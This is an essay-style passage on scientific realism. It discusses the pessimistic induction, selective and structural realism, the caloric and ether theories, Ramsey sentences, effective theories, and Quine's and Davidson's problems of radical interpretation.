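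K. Brad Wray replied in 2013 that people could have made Fahrbach's argument in earlier periods. If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, then at any date about 87 per cent of all the work so far was done in the previous 59 years, which is the time between 1950 and Fahrbach's paper. A physicist in 1900 could have pointed out that belief in the ether had lasted through most of the scientific work ever done, but Einstein dispensed with the ether five years later. Geology is also a problem for Fahrbach, because after 1950 geologists stopped believing that the continents were fixed.

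In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach argues instead that today's best theories have had far more predictive success than any refuted theory. This is a better argument because it depends on the amount of evidence, not just how recent it is. It still has to be made theory by theory, and it is much more convincing for the germ theory of disease than for speculative physics.

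### Which parts of a theory earned its success?

*Selective realists* accept that many successful theories were false, but hold that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it. Kitcher distinguishes *working posits*, which scientists use in their explanations, from *presuppositional posits*, which apparently must exist if the explanations are true. He puts the ether in the second group. Psillos similarly asks whether scientists could have made a successful prediction without a given assumption or one invented just to replace it.

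In 2017 Peter Vickers defended a simpler test. Under this test, an assumption gets no credit for a successful prediction if it helped only by implying something weaker that would have been enough. Suppose someone predicts that a locked box will sink because it is full of gold. The prediction needs only the weaker assumption that the box is denser than water, which explains the success even if the box turns out to contain lead. Vickers worries that we could keep weakening a theory's assumptions until only its mathematical structure was left, which is all that structural realists believe in.

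Kyle Stanford objects that selective realists rely on hindsight to identify the parts of an old theory that made it successful. They use today's theories to decide both which parts were true and which parts produced the success, so it is no surprise when these turn out to be the same parts.

Psillos answers that scientists can often tell what made a theory successful before they have a replacement. Mercury's orbit turns by roughly 574 arc-seconds each century (an arc-second is 1/3,600 of a degree). Newtonian astronomers could attribute about 531 of these to the pull of the other planets before Einstein explained the rest, and Einstein made sure that his theory gave Newton's law as an approximation. But Maxwell's confidence in the ether supports Stanford. If one of the best physicists of the century could not tell that the ether was dispensable, today's physicists may be making similar mistakes.

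Vickers later proposed a criterion that doesn't require anyone to separate theories into parts. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), he argues that a finding will last if at least 95 per cent of a large, international and diverse community of relevant scientists would call it a fact. He says scientists have never overturned a finding that met this criterion. Phlogiston didn't meet it, because its supporters belonged to a small and mostly European community. But communities as large and diverse as Vickers requires are fairly recent, so his criterion has a short record, like Fahrbach's period of stability.

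### Theories nobody has thought of

Stanford's own argument for pessimism is that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. This matters because scientists often accept a theory after ruling out its rivals, which is safe only if they have thought of all the serious ones. In 1859, for example, Le Verrier could consider an unseen planet as an explanation for Mercury's orbit, but nobody had yet conceived of gravity as the curvature of spacetime.

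Ruhmkorff points out that past failures can also be encouraging. If Hercule Poirot clears five suspects, he has more reason to suspect the sixth, provided that the murderer is on his list.

Ruhmkorff uses an imaginary urn to show what happens when the list of candidate theories may be incomplete. The urn started with 99 white balls and one red ball, which stands for the true theory, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the red ball leaked out before anyone drew. After 90 white balls have been drawn, the chance that the red one is missing has risen to 53 per cent, but the chance that the next ball is red has also risen, from 0.9 per cent to nearly 5 per cent. How pessimistic we should be therefore depends on how likely a leak was at the start, and nobody knows the equivalent probability for science.

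Ruhmkorff also objects that past oversights show only that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives when there are some, not that today's theories have good alternatives. This objection seems right for the claim that viruses cause measles, since it is hard to imagine a serious rival. It is less reassuring for physics at scales far smaller than any experiment can probe, where theorists have much less evidence to rule out rivals.

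### Choosing a theory of reference to get the answer

How many past terms count as failures also depends on which theory of reference we use. Kitcher's account lets some uses of "dephlogisticated air" refer to oxygen, and Psillos's lets "ether" refer to the electromagnetic field, so both can remove examples from Laudan's list. Bishop and Stich call this kind of move the *flight to reference* and warn against settling what exists by choosing a theory of reference.

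Bishop (2003), in *The pessimistic induction, the flight to reference and the metaphysical zoo*, illustrates the danger with a man who believes that conscious beings called Gremlins cause light and produce beer in Ecuador. The man asks a friend to draw the shade because the Gremlins are hurting his eyes. We can reasonably interpret "Gremlins" as referring to light, even though Gremlins don't exist. Similarly, Kitcher can interpret Priestley as talking about oxygen without himself believing in dephlogisticated air.

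Bishop thinks that pessimists can avoid theories of reference. They can list everything that today's theories use to explain light and check whether any item is the ether. If none is, the ether doesn't exist. This works well for clear cases such as Vulcan, but not for disputed ones. Bishop says that the light waves of nineteenth-century physics don't exist because light consists of photons. Many physicists would say that those waves do exist and that Maxwell was wrong about what carries them. Whether Maxwell's waves are the same as theirs depends on how much of his description must be true for his term to refer to them, and theories of reference disagree about that.

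The warning is still useful for judging current terms. "Dark energy" is the name for whatever is making the universe expand faster and faster. Under a simple causal theory, the term would refer as easily as "Vulcan" would, but that wouldn't show whether the cause is a form of energy.

### Which terms look secure?

The most secure terms name things that scientists can detect in several independent ways. "Atom" became secure this way in the early twentieth century, when Jean Perrin and others got matching figures for the size and weight of atoms from different phenomena, and most remaining sceptics accepted that atoms exist. "Virus", "DNA" and "oxygen" now look at least as safe. Biologists can photograph viruses, read their genes and make vaccines against them. They may still revise much of what they say about viruses, but it is hard to see how the word could turn out to refer to nothing.

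The least secure terms come from fundamental physics, which even Fahrbach treats as a special case. "Superstring" and "preon" (a proposed component of quarks) could easily turn out to refer to nothing. Their failure would not support Laudan, because the theories that use them have not had the kind of success he was discussing.

"Dark matter" is harder to judge. Astronomers infer it from gravitational effects, as Le Verrier inferred both Neptune and Vulcan. They have much better evidence than he had for Vulcan, including the rotation of galaxies and the way galaxy clusters bend light. But all of this evidence is gravitational, so a new theory of gravity could still explain it without unseen matter.

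Many other terms are more likely to split, as "mass" and "memory" did, than to turn out empty. "Schizophrenia" is a good candidate, because psychiatrists have suspected since Eugen Bleuler introduced the word in 1908 that it covers several diseases.

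## What survives when caloric and the ether are given up?

Scientists can get right answers from a theory whose central term seems to refer to nothing. The caloric theory of heat and the ether theory of light are the best-studied examples. Physicists gave up both but still use results first derived from them.

Supporters of the caloric theory thought of heat as a weightless fluid whose particles repel one another. According to Norton, in *Causation as Folk Science*, they took temperature to measure the fluid's density, so caloric flowed from hot bodies to cold ones as it spread from denser regions to thinner ones. The repulsion explained why most things expand when heated. Some caloric could be "latent", or hidden, which explained why melting ice takes in heat without getting warmer.

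Caloric theorists also held that caloric could not be created or destroyed. Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed this when they measured heat by the amount of ice it melted, as *Elementary Concepts and Fundamental Laws of the Theory of Heat* (2018) points out.

### Laplace and the speed of sound

Newton calculated the speed of sound as the square root of the air's pressure divided by its density. With modern figures for air at 0°C, this gives about 280 metres per second, but the true speed is about 331. Newton knew his result was too low, and suggested that sound crosses the solid particles of air instantly. Finn, in *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, reports that eighteenth-century physicists rejected this explanation but had no better one.

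Laplace had found the reason by 1802. Newton's formula assumes that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave compresses it. But compression warms air, as in a bicycle pump, and a sound wave compresses it too quickly for the heat to escape. The warmed air pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster.

In 1816 Laplace stated the correction exactly. It takes more heat to warm air by one degree if the air is free to expand than if its volume is fixed. The ratio of the two amounts is about 1.4, and Newton's speed has to be multiplied by its square root:

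280 × √1.4 ≈ 331 metres per second

Laplace explained all this by saying that caloric passed between its free and latent forms. He did not yet have a good value for the ratio, so he inferred one from an experiment in which raising the pressure of air by 36 per cent seemed to raise its heat content by 24 per cent. He divided 36 by 24 to get 1.5, which put the speed of sound at 345 metres per second, against a measured 337. Finn notes that the experiment was wrong and that the heat content should also have risen by 36 per cent. By Laplace's reasoning, the ratio would then have been 1, and Newton's speed would have needed no correction.

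In 1823 Laplace used a new experiment that measured the ratio more directly. It gave 1.3748, from which he calculated a speed of about 337 metres per second. Finn says this calculation was essentially independent of any theory of heat.

### Carnot and the steam engine

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine can get from a given amount of heat. He compared an engine to a water mill, where water turns the wheel by falling and none of it is used up. He thought caloric drives an engine in the same way, by falling from the hot boiler to the cold condenser without any being lost.

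Carnot concluded that no engine can get more work from a given amount of heat than a reversible one, which can also run backwards and use work to carry heat from cold to hot. Suppose, in modern units, that a reversible engine gets 20 joules of work from 100 joules of heat, and that another engine gets 25. We could use 20 of those 25 joules to run the reversible engine backwards, which would return the 100 joules of heat to the boiler. If caloric is conserved, the other engine delivers 100 joules to the condenser and the reversed engine takes 100 out. The only net change is a gain of 5 joules of work, which Carnot ruled out as perpetual motion.

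Carnot's conclusion was right. Physicists now write the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work as 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the boiler and condenser, measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100°C (373 kelvins) and a condenser at 20°C (293 kelvins), the limit is about 21 per cent.

But heat is not conserved. LibreTexts' *Caloric Calories Heat and Energy* reports that Count Rumford found in the 1790s that boring a cannon went on producing heat in proportion to the work done. Carnot was still using the caloric theory a quarter of a century later. Mendoza (1961), in *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics*, notes that half a century passed after Rumford's experiments before James Joule used paddle wheels to measure accurately how much heat a given amount of work produces. About 4.2 joules of work will warm a gram of water by one degree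 Celsius.

Engines do the reverse and turn heat into work. An engine that gets 20 joules of work from 100 joules of heat passes only 80 to the condenser. Carnot's argument then fails, because the rival engine no longer produces work from nothing. It delivers 75 joules to the condenser and the reversed engine takes out 80, so the extra 5 joules of work come from the condenser's heat. To rule out the rival, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson had to add a new principle around 1850, the second law of thermodynamics. According to one version, no engine working in a cycle can take heat from a single body and turn it all into work with no other effect.

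### Did the successes depend on caloric?

Psillos, a selective realist, argues that neither success depended on heat being a material substance. Hasok Chang replies in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2003) that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes.

Psillos has the better argument about sound. Laplace changed his account of caloric several times in twenty years but kept the same correction to the speed of sound. Although he used beliefs about caloric to get the ratio of 1.5 from the faulty experiment, physicists later discarded that step without losing anything.

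The case of the steam engine supports Chang. In *Small-r realism*, Norton (2026) rejects Psillos's claim that Carnot relied only on the impossibility of perpetual motion and assumed nothing about the conservation of heat. If heat can become work, it is natural to guess that all of it can, and Carnot would have had no reason to think that some must always pass to the condenser. The example of the two engines supports Norton, since the argument fails without the conservation of heat. The second law can replace that assumption, but nobody had stated that law by 1824.

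The two sides also disagree about how firmly Lavoisier and the chemist Joseph Black believed that heat was material. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical accuracy can settle this. But knowing what a scientist believed does not settle which assumptions their calculations needed.

Carnot's comparison with a water mill is almost exactly right if it is applied to *entropy* instead of caloric. When heat enters or leaves a body at a steady temperature, the entropy transferred is the heat divided by that temperature. The table shows what happens when 373 joules of heat leave a boiler at 373 kelvins for a condenser at 293 kelvins, in one case through an ideal engine and in the other along a metal bar.

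| Process | Heat leaving the boiler | Heat reaching the condenser | Entropy leaving the boiler | Entropy reaching the condenser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal engine | 373 J | 293 J | 1 J/K | 1 J/K |
| Metal bar | 373 J | 373 J | 1 J/K | 1.27 J/K |

In the engine, as much entropy leaves as enters. The work is 80 joules, which is the entropy multiplied by the drop of 80 degrees, just as the work from a water mill is the weight of the water multiplied by its fall. The physicist Hugh Callendar proposed in 1911 that Carnot's caloric was really entropy. But in the bar, heat is conserved and entropy increases.

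Heat fits what people said about caloric in metal bars, and entropy fits what Carnot said about it in ideal engines, but neither fits both. So "caloric" may be less like "phlogiston" than it first seems, and more like Newton's "mass". Norton is more cautious in his paper on causation. He says that where no heat turns into work, heat behaves just as if it were a conserved fluid, and that caloric therefore has a "derivative reality". He does not say that heat is a fluid, or that "caloric" referred to heat all along.

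### Fresnel's equations without the ether

The case for structural realism usually starts with light. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether, and in the 1820s he worked out how much of it a surface reflects. For light vibrating in the plane that contains the incoming and reflected rays, his equation is:

R/I = tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

Here I and R are the amplitudes, or sizes, of the incoming and reflected vibrations. The ray makes an angle i outside the glass and r inside it, both measured from a line at right angles to the surface.

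Suppose that light strikes glass almost head-on. Both angles are then tiny, so we can replace each tangent by the angle itself. Ordinary glass has a refractive index of 1.5, which means that i is 1.5 times r when the angles are small. The equation becomes:

R/I = (1.5r − r) / (1.5r + r) = 0.5/2.5 = 0.2

Brightness depends on the square of the amplitude, so the surface reflects 0.2², or 4 per cent, of the light. The equation also predicts that the surface reflects none of the light vibrating in this plane when i and r add up to 90 degrees, which for this glass happens when i is about 56 degrees.

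Maxwell's theory gives exactly the same equation, so a physicist who no longer believes in the ether still gets 4 per cent. For Fresnel, I and R were distances that bits of the ether moved, and he assumed that the ether on the two sides of the surface moved together along it. In Maxwell's theory, I and R are strengths of an electric field, and the parts of the electric and magnetic fields that run along the surface have to match on both sides.

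John Worrall made this example famous in 1989. He wrote that "Fresnel completely misidentified the nature of light" but attributed the right structure to it. He credited the idea to Henri Poincaré, who held that Fresnel's equations were still true because they expressed relations, which lasted even as scientists changed their minds about what was related. This explains how Fresnel's theory could correctly imply that there is a bright spot in the shadow of a disc, although there is no ether.

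The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) reports that Psillos holds that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, while Worrall thinks asking whether it did misses the point. The entry adds that the ether has much more in common with a field than modern atoms have with the indivisible particles of antiquity, yet physicists kept the word "atom" and dropped "ether". Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, argues that such accidents of vocabulary mislead philosophers, because dropping a word can hide how much of the theory survived. We can correctly say how much light glass reflects without deciding whether "ether" referred to something, but we can't say what the ether is made of without deciding that.

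### What we can know and what there is

Structural realism has two main forms, which James Ladyman distinguished in 1998. Worrall's is *epistemic*, a claim about knowledge. There may be things behind the equations, but we can know only how they are related. Ladyman's own is *ontic*, a claim about what exists. He and Don Ross stated its boldest form in 2007: "There are no things. Structure is all there is."

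Quantum physics makes the ontic version seem less strange. Swapping two coins, one showing heads and the other tails, gives a new arrangement, but physicists do not count swapping two electrons as giving a new state. This suggests that electrons may not be separate individuals in the way that coins are. The obvious objection is that a relation needs things to relate. Some defenders answer that there are things, but that they are nothing over and above their places in the structure. This view is easier to accept, but it gives up the claim that there are no things.

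Both versions need structure to survive when theories change. Fresnel's equations are an unusually good example because they survived unaltered, but Worrall says that old equations more often reappear as limiting cases of new ones. Caloric is a harder test because its conservation is a relation between amounts. If structure includes the rule that as much heat leaves an engine as enters it, part of the structure was false. A structural realist can reply that the rule is nearly true when the temperature drop is small. An engine running between 373 and 372 kelvins can turn at most 0.27 per cent of the heat it takes in into work, and the rest leaves as heat. Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, tested which claims of the caloric theory survive in the modern one and concluded that the results support structural realism.

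In *Small-r realism*, Norton objects that we can reliably identify the lasting structure only in hindsight. He and Jonathan Bain traced theories of the electron from J. J. Thomson's work in 1897 to modern particle physics. They found that one part, a mathematical expression from which the electron's behaviour follows, had stayed remarkably stable. But Thomson could not have known that this part would last. He did have good evidence that electrons were charged particles, and Norton thinks it irrational to tell him to believe only in the structure.

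### Ramsey's sentence and Newman's objection

Structural realists need a way to state what a theory says about structure without saying what the related things are like. Many use a device that the philosopher Frank Ramsey described in 1929. As in Lewis's method, we replace the theoretical terms with variables, but here the words we keep are those for things people can observe. We then say that something fits:

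∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ)

This is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*. For example, in Fresnel's theory, movements of the ether produce light, and larger movements produce brighter light. The Ramsey sentence for that part, which Fresnel and Maxwell could both accept, states only that there is some varying quantity that produces light, and that larger variations produce brighter light.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman found a serious problem with this kind of approach while replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose a detective announces that there are three people in a room, and that some relation links the first to the second and the second to the third, and holds between no others. Logicians count any list of pairs as a relation. If the people are Ann, Bob and Carla, the list "Ann and Bob, Bob and Carla" is enough to make the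 announcement true, so we learn only how many people there are.

Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman. Newman's objection also threatens Ramsey sentences, although they keep their observational words. If any list can count as a relation, a Ramsey sentence is true as long as the theory is right about everything observable and there are enough unobserved things to make up the lists. Someone who believes only the Ramsey sentence of Maxwell's theory then believes hardly more than someone who trusts its predictions and has no opinion about what lies behind them.

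In *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, Worrall says that he and Elie Zahar have rebutted such criticisms. They have replied, for example, that a Ramsey sentence is not bare structure, since its observational terms connect it to the world. This shows that the sentence isn't trivial, but not that it contains much information about anything unobserved.

Another reply counts only real relations, such as causing or being heavier than, and excludes arbitrary lists. This blocks Newman's objection. But knowing that a relation is causal requires knowing more than its structure, so an epistemic structural realist who gives this reply has to give up the claim that structure is all we know.

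Ladyman's structure is *modal*, meaning it covers what would happen as well as what does happen. We can use Fresnel's equation, but not a list of pairs, to calculate how much light would be reflected if we tilted the glass. This seems the best reply, because physicists kept laws of this kind when they gave up the ether. It also brings structural realism closer to ordinary realism, since the "structure" now includes laws and perhaps causes.

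### What an answer about caloric can keep

The question "How much caloric flows from the hot body to the cold one?" has a good answer if we take it to be about heat. Suppose a copper bar one metre long and one square centimetre in cross-section joins boiling water to melting ice, and loses no heat through its sides. About 4 joules pass along it each second, enough to melt some 43 grams of ice in an hour. A believer in caloric could weigh the meltwater and agree on the amount melted. Laplace's formula for the speed of sound and Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines also survive, although Carnot's limit needs a different proof.

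The assumption that all the caloric entering an engine comes out again doesn't carry over either. Some of the heat becomes work, so the amount that reaches the condenser is the heat that entered minus the heat that became work.

The idea that a body contains a definite amount of caloric does not survive. Laplace relied on it when he compared the heat contents of air at two pressures. But we can warm a kettle of water with a flame or by stirring it hard, and no test afterwards can tell which we did. The water has more energy than it had when it was cold, but there is no fact about how much of that energy is heat. "Heat" names energy moving from one body to another, so there can be a true answer to how much caloric flowed into the water, but not to how much the water contains.

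## When is it right to answer in the terms of a superseded theory?

The caloric theory, which treats heat as a conserved fluid, gives the right answer for a copper bar but the wrong one for a steam engine. Someone who knows where it stops working can still use it safely. An *effective theory* is one that is accurate within a stated range of conditions and is not meant to apply outside it. Many physicists now think of even their best theories this way. In *Effective theories are the key*, the physicist Lisa Randall writes that a new theory "doesn't negate the existing theory" but shows that the existing one is an approximation.

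### Galileo's law as the start of a series

Galileo held that all bodies near the ground fall with the same constant acceleration, g, if we ignore air resistance. It is about 9.8 metres per second per second. On Newton's theory, the acceleration depends on the distance from the Earth's centre, so it gets smaller with height. If R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and z is the height, the acceleration is:

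g × R²/(R + z)² = g × (1 − 2z/R + 3z²/R² − …)

In Newton's theory, the acceleration of a falling body can be written as a series in powers of its height above the ground, and Galileo's law of constant acceleration is the first term. At a height of 10 km, the second term lowers the acceleration by 0.3 per cent, and the third changes it by less than a thousandth of a per cent. At 400 km, where the International Space Station orbits, the acceleration is about 11 per cent lower than at the ground.

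People could have estimated where Galileo's law fails before they had Newton's. Rivat describes the method, which is to add corrections of unknown size:

g × (1 + a₁(z/z₀) + a₂(z/z₀)² + …)

The distance z₀ is the *cut-off*, the height at which the corrections become as large as the original law. Suppose a balloonist finds that falling bodies accelerate 0.094 per cent less 3 km up than at the ground. Physicists usually start by guessing that numbers like a₁ are about 1 in size, which puts z₀ at 3 km divided by 0.00094, or about 3,200 km. The true cut-off is the Earth's radius, about twice that. But the estimate is good enough to show that Galileo's law shouldn't be used for the Moon, and the balloonist can make it without a theory of why the law fails.

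### A correction to Newton's law

Newton's law is also the first term of a series, one that breaks down at very short distances. Wells (2011), in *When effective theories predict*, imagines a physicist called Bob who tries to explain Mercury's orbit before Einstein does. In Newton's theory, it takes an energy of GMm/r to remove a planet of mass m from a distance r to far away from the Sun, where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant. Bob adds the simplest correction, with an unknown length L:

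GMm/r × (1 + L/r)

This makes each planet's orbit turn slowly. If L is 4.4 km, Bob gets Mercury's unexplained 43 arc-seconds per century. With the same L, Venus's orbit should turn by 8.6 arc-seconds per century and Earth's by 3.8. The measured values are 8.4 ± 4.8 and 5.0 ± 1.2, so both predictions fit.

The correction changes the Sun's pull on Mercury by less than two parts in ten million. But it grows at shorter distances, and Bob's formula gives nonsense for orbits within about 9 km of the Sun's centre. No planet could orbit that close to the Sun's centre, because the Sun's radius is 700,000 km, but a star of the same mass might in principle be small enough. General relativity implies that such a star would become a black hole if it shrank to a radius of about 3 km. Bob's 4.4 km is therefore a good estimate of where Newton's theory fails completely.

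The astronomer Simon Newcomb rejected laws like Bob's in 1882 because the correction would swamp Newton's law at very short distances. That is a good objection to a law meant to hold everywhere, but in an effective theory it only sets the distance below which we should stop using the formula.

Wells also argues that physicists should have expected Mercury's orbit to behave this way, because they should expect every correction that a theory's symmetries allow. This is easier to say in hindsight, since the correction might have been too small to detect and the symmetries don't determine which correction matters most. Wells's other imaginary physicist, Alice, uses L²/r² instead of L/r. When she fits her formula to Mercury, it gives only 1.4 arc-seconds for the Earth, well below the measured value.

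### Rivat's three conditions

Rivat uses these limits in a theory of reference. He holds that a term refers to something only if we can specify that thing within the range where the term's theory is accurate. He revises Psillos's three conditions to include the range:

- **Causal link.** Scientists introduced the term, or use it, to pick out the cause of certain phenomena within the range where the theory is accurate.
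- **Satisfaction.** That cause fits the theory's core description, as in Psillos's version.
- **Tracking.** The core description is tied to the same range.

Ernest Rutherford's discovery of the atomic nucleus illustrates the conditions. Around 1911 he explained why a few of the positively charged particles fired at thin metal foil bounced back by proposing that each atom has a tiny, heavy, charged centre. The fastest particles came within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres of the centre of a gold atom, roughly four times the radius that physicists now give its nucleus. So "nucleus" referred to a compact charged lump, whatever was inside it. Rutherford could treat the lump as a point in his calculations, but his experiments couldn't test that description, so it didn't help fix what the word referred to. The word therefore still referred to the same thing when physicists found that nuclei contain protons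 and neutrons.

On Rivat's account, Newton's "gravitational force" refers to a relation between massive bodies that are far apart and moving slowly. The first few terms of the series give its strength. Galileo's "heaviness" also refers to something real, a property of bodies near the ground. Galileo thought of it as internal to each body and Newton did not, but Rivat argues that the two descriptions don't conflict because they apply to different ranges. If we consider only bodies near the ground and leave the Earth out, Newton's formula reduces to a constant that we can treat as a property of the bodies.

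This is the least convincing part of his account. The Earth still pulls on a stone when we leave the Earth out of the description. On the Moon, the same stone would fall with about a sixth of the acceleration, though nothing inside it had changed. Rivat accepts that the details need more work.

"Ether" fails his test because Maxwell's ether was supposed to carry light by the mechanical action of tiny particles, and nobody could run experiments at such short distances. "Light wave" passes because experiments had shown that light behaves as a wave over longer distances, whatever the ether was made of. A physicist in 1870 could have seen this difference without any later theory, which partly answers Stanford's complaint that realists rely on hindsight.

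"Phlogiston" fails to refer for a similar reason. Chemists had good evidence that burning bodies exchange something with their surroundings, and Rivat allows that "principle of combustion" could refer to it. But phlogiston was by definition something burning bodies give off, and many chemists added that it was lighter than air. Rivat says they had no independent way to test such details.

These verdicts depend on what we include in the core description, which Rivat takes as given. He includes the ether's mechanical structure, but with Psillos's thinner description, "ether" might refer to the electromagnetic field even under Rivat's conditions. Rivat's account is also harder to apply in chemistry, where the range is partly a list of substances and reactions rather than a span of distances or speeds.

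### Are nuclei and forces real, or only useful?

Rivat assumes that both nuclei and the smaller things that make them up exist. One defence of this assumption extends Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description. The philosopher of physics David Wallace applies it to tigers. Nobody could predict a hunt by following every electron in the jungle, but a zoologist can predict a good deal by talking about tigers and their prey. Wallace counts tigers as real because theories that mention them are so useful for explanation and prediction. Ladyman and Ross hold that what exists depends on the scale at which we describe the world. Ladyman and Lorenzetti apply this approach to superseded theories, and count the caloric theory and Newtonian gravitation as approximately true in a restricted sense.

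The opposing view is that such talk is only useful. Laura Ruetsche, in *Pragmatism, Perennialism, and the Physics of Ignorance*, quotes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that accepting a new kind of entity is a practical decision. He wrote that we can judge the decision as "more or less expedient" but not as true or false.

Saatsi (2022), in *(In)effective realism?*, objects that realism about effective theories lets in too many things. He is criticizing Egg (2021), who in *Quantum ontology without speculation* defends realism about things that need not be fundamental, such as the spin of particles. Gravity illustrates the objection. In Newton's theory, a force pulls a freely falling stone down, but in general relativity no force acts on the stone, which follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime. If both theories describe real things, a force both acts and does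 not act on the stone.

Realists have a good reply about nuclei and tigers. Physicists who learned about quarks did not have to deny that nuclei exist, since they could say that nuclei are made of quarks. De Haro (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Emergence for the Physical Sciences*, argues that a coarser theory can refer to something new, such as the magnetization of a piece of iron, even if physicists can derive that theory from a finer one. Butterfield (2026), in *Renormalisation and Realism*, adds that we can refer to an object objectively without thinking it fundamental. One of his examples is insulin, which he describes as a ring of 52 amino acids. Human insulin has 51, in two linked chains, but he is still plainly referring to insulin.

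The reply works less well for gravitational force. Realists can keep the relation between the bodies, as Rivat does, but they have to give up the Newtonian claim that a force acts on a falling stone, because general relativity conflicts with it.

### Can we estimate the effect of physics nobody has imagined?

Particle physicists have a method for showing that unknown physics at high energies hardly affects what they measure at low ones. They start with a theory that covers very high energies, average over the high-energy details, and calculate how the strength of each interaction changes. Ruetsche (2025) explains in *A Problem of Scale* that, for a simple kind of field, only three terms matter much at low energies, however many interactions the high-energy theory contains. The others shrink with the ratio of the low energy to the high one. If that ratio is one to a thousand, a term that depends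 on its square shrinks to a millionth.

Ruetsche doubts that this should reassure realists. She argued in *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018) that such results only make the sceptic's doubts "retreat a level". The calculation covers a certain space of theories, and the theory that replaces today's may lie outside it. According to *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018), the method assumes that the high-energy theory describes the same fields as the low-energy one. The true theory might not be about fields.

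Galileo's law has the same problem. In 1672 the astronomer Jean Richer took a pendulum clock from Paris to Cayenne, near the equator, where it lost about two and a half minutes a day. It slowed mainly because the Earth's spin and bulge make g about half a per cent smaller at the equator than at the poles. Someone who had corrected the law only for height would have expected g to be the same everywhere at sea level. Wells, too, considers only corrections to Newton's law that fade with distance. These would not reveal a failure of the law across a whole galaxy, which some physicists suspect occurs.

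Fraser (2018) suggests that taking one theory at a time makes it easier to say what will survive. Rivat admits that nothing can guarantee survival, but he thinks that if a description stays the same under many plausible alternatives, we have more reason to expect it to last than to suspend judgement. Butterfield is more confident. He quotes Myrvold's remark that it is hard to find anything scientists widely took to be firmly established but later rejected, although Maxwell's confidence in the ether looks like a counterexample.

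A better answer to Ruetsche is that any future theory has to agree with measurements people have already made. A stone dropped from 20 metres will still take about two seconds to land. Her doubts apply to conditions nobody has tested, and to whether a future theory will contain anything like a force or a field. An old theory's predictions for tested conditions are therefore more likely to survive than its account of what exists.

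### Three requirements for an answer in old terms

It is right to answer in an old theory's terms if the question falls within the theory's range, the error is too small to matter for the asker's purpose, and the answerer mentions the theory's limits where the asker might run into them.

Suppose a student asks how long a stone takes to fall from a 100-metre tower. Galileo's law gives 4.5 seconds. The weakening of gravity with height changes this by less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so the student doesn't need to hear about it. The answer should mention air resistance, which matters much more.

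A geologist looking for ore needs a different answer, even near the ground. A buried ore body may change g by only about one part in a million, and carrying her instrument up a flight of stairs changes the reading by about as much. If she asks whether g is the same upstairs, "yes" would be wrong for her purpose, though it would be good enough for the student.

Newton's theory is good enough to tell someone when the Space Station will pass overhead. An engineer designing a satellite navigation system needs to know the theory's limits, because the clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels more than 11 km in that time, so without a correction from relativity the system would soon give useless positions.

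A word that refers to nothing needs more care, even when the old theory gives the right practical advice. If someone in 1780 only wants fuel, we can leave out phlogiston and say that charcoal burns and ash doesn't.

These requirements are hard to apply to "species" because there is no series of corrections. Galileo's error at 20 km is about twice his error at 10 km, but we have no similar way to estimate how much a count of bird species will change under a different definition. Whoever answers has to say which definition the count uses.

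The small size of an old theory's numerical errors doesn't justify using it to answer questions about what something really is. Newton's predictions for a falling stone are very accurate, but that doesn't make "yes" an approximately correct answer to whether gravity is really a force. General relativity is probably not the final theory either. Wells expects a deeper theory to replace it and concludes that "There is no correct theory." A better answer is that physicists can treat gravity as a force in nearly all calculations about falling stones and planets, that their best current theory describes it as the curvature of spacetime, and that they expect this theory to have limits too.

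## How should an interpreter choose between readings of a question?

A physicist knows what someone means when they ask whether gravity is really a force. With an older or stranger question, the interpreter first has to work out what the asker's words mean, mainly from what the asker says and does. Philosophers study an extreme form of this problem called *radical interpretation*, in which the interpreter starts with no knowledge of the speaker's beliefs or what their words mean.

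What people say depends on both what they mean by their words and what they believe. Suppose a woman calls emeralds "blue". She may use "blue" for the colour we call green, in which case she is right about emeralds, or she may mean what we mean by "blue" and be wrong about them. The example comes from Donald Davidson, who named the problem in 1973. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he thought an interpreter could adopt either reading and stick to it, and that nothing in the world would show which was correct. If she also calls grass and limes "blue", most of us would say that she uses the word differently. But that conclusion relies on a rule about how to interpret people, which we can't get from observing her.

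Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together. If a chemist says that charcoal is rich in phlogiston, the interpreter could take him to have either a true belief about something we call by another name or a false belief about charcoal.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

W. V. O. Quine gave the best-known example in 1960. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. When she points to other rabbits and asks "Gavagai?", he agrees, but he disagrees when she points to an owl. His answers fit both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" as translations, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one.

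The interpreter could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask the speaker whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she would have to use the expression she translates as "is the same as", and it might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". In that case, he would say yes even if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Noam Chomsky objected that the evidence in every science is compatible with rival theories, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation is different, because someone who knew every physical fact still couldn't rule out either translation. Other critics point out that the argument applies to our own words too, so nobody could know whether they meant rabbits or rabbit parts.

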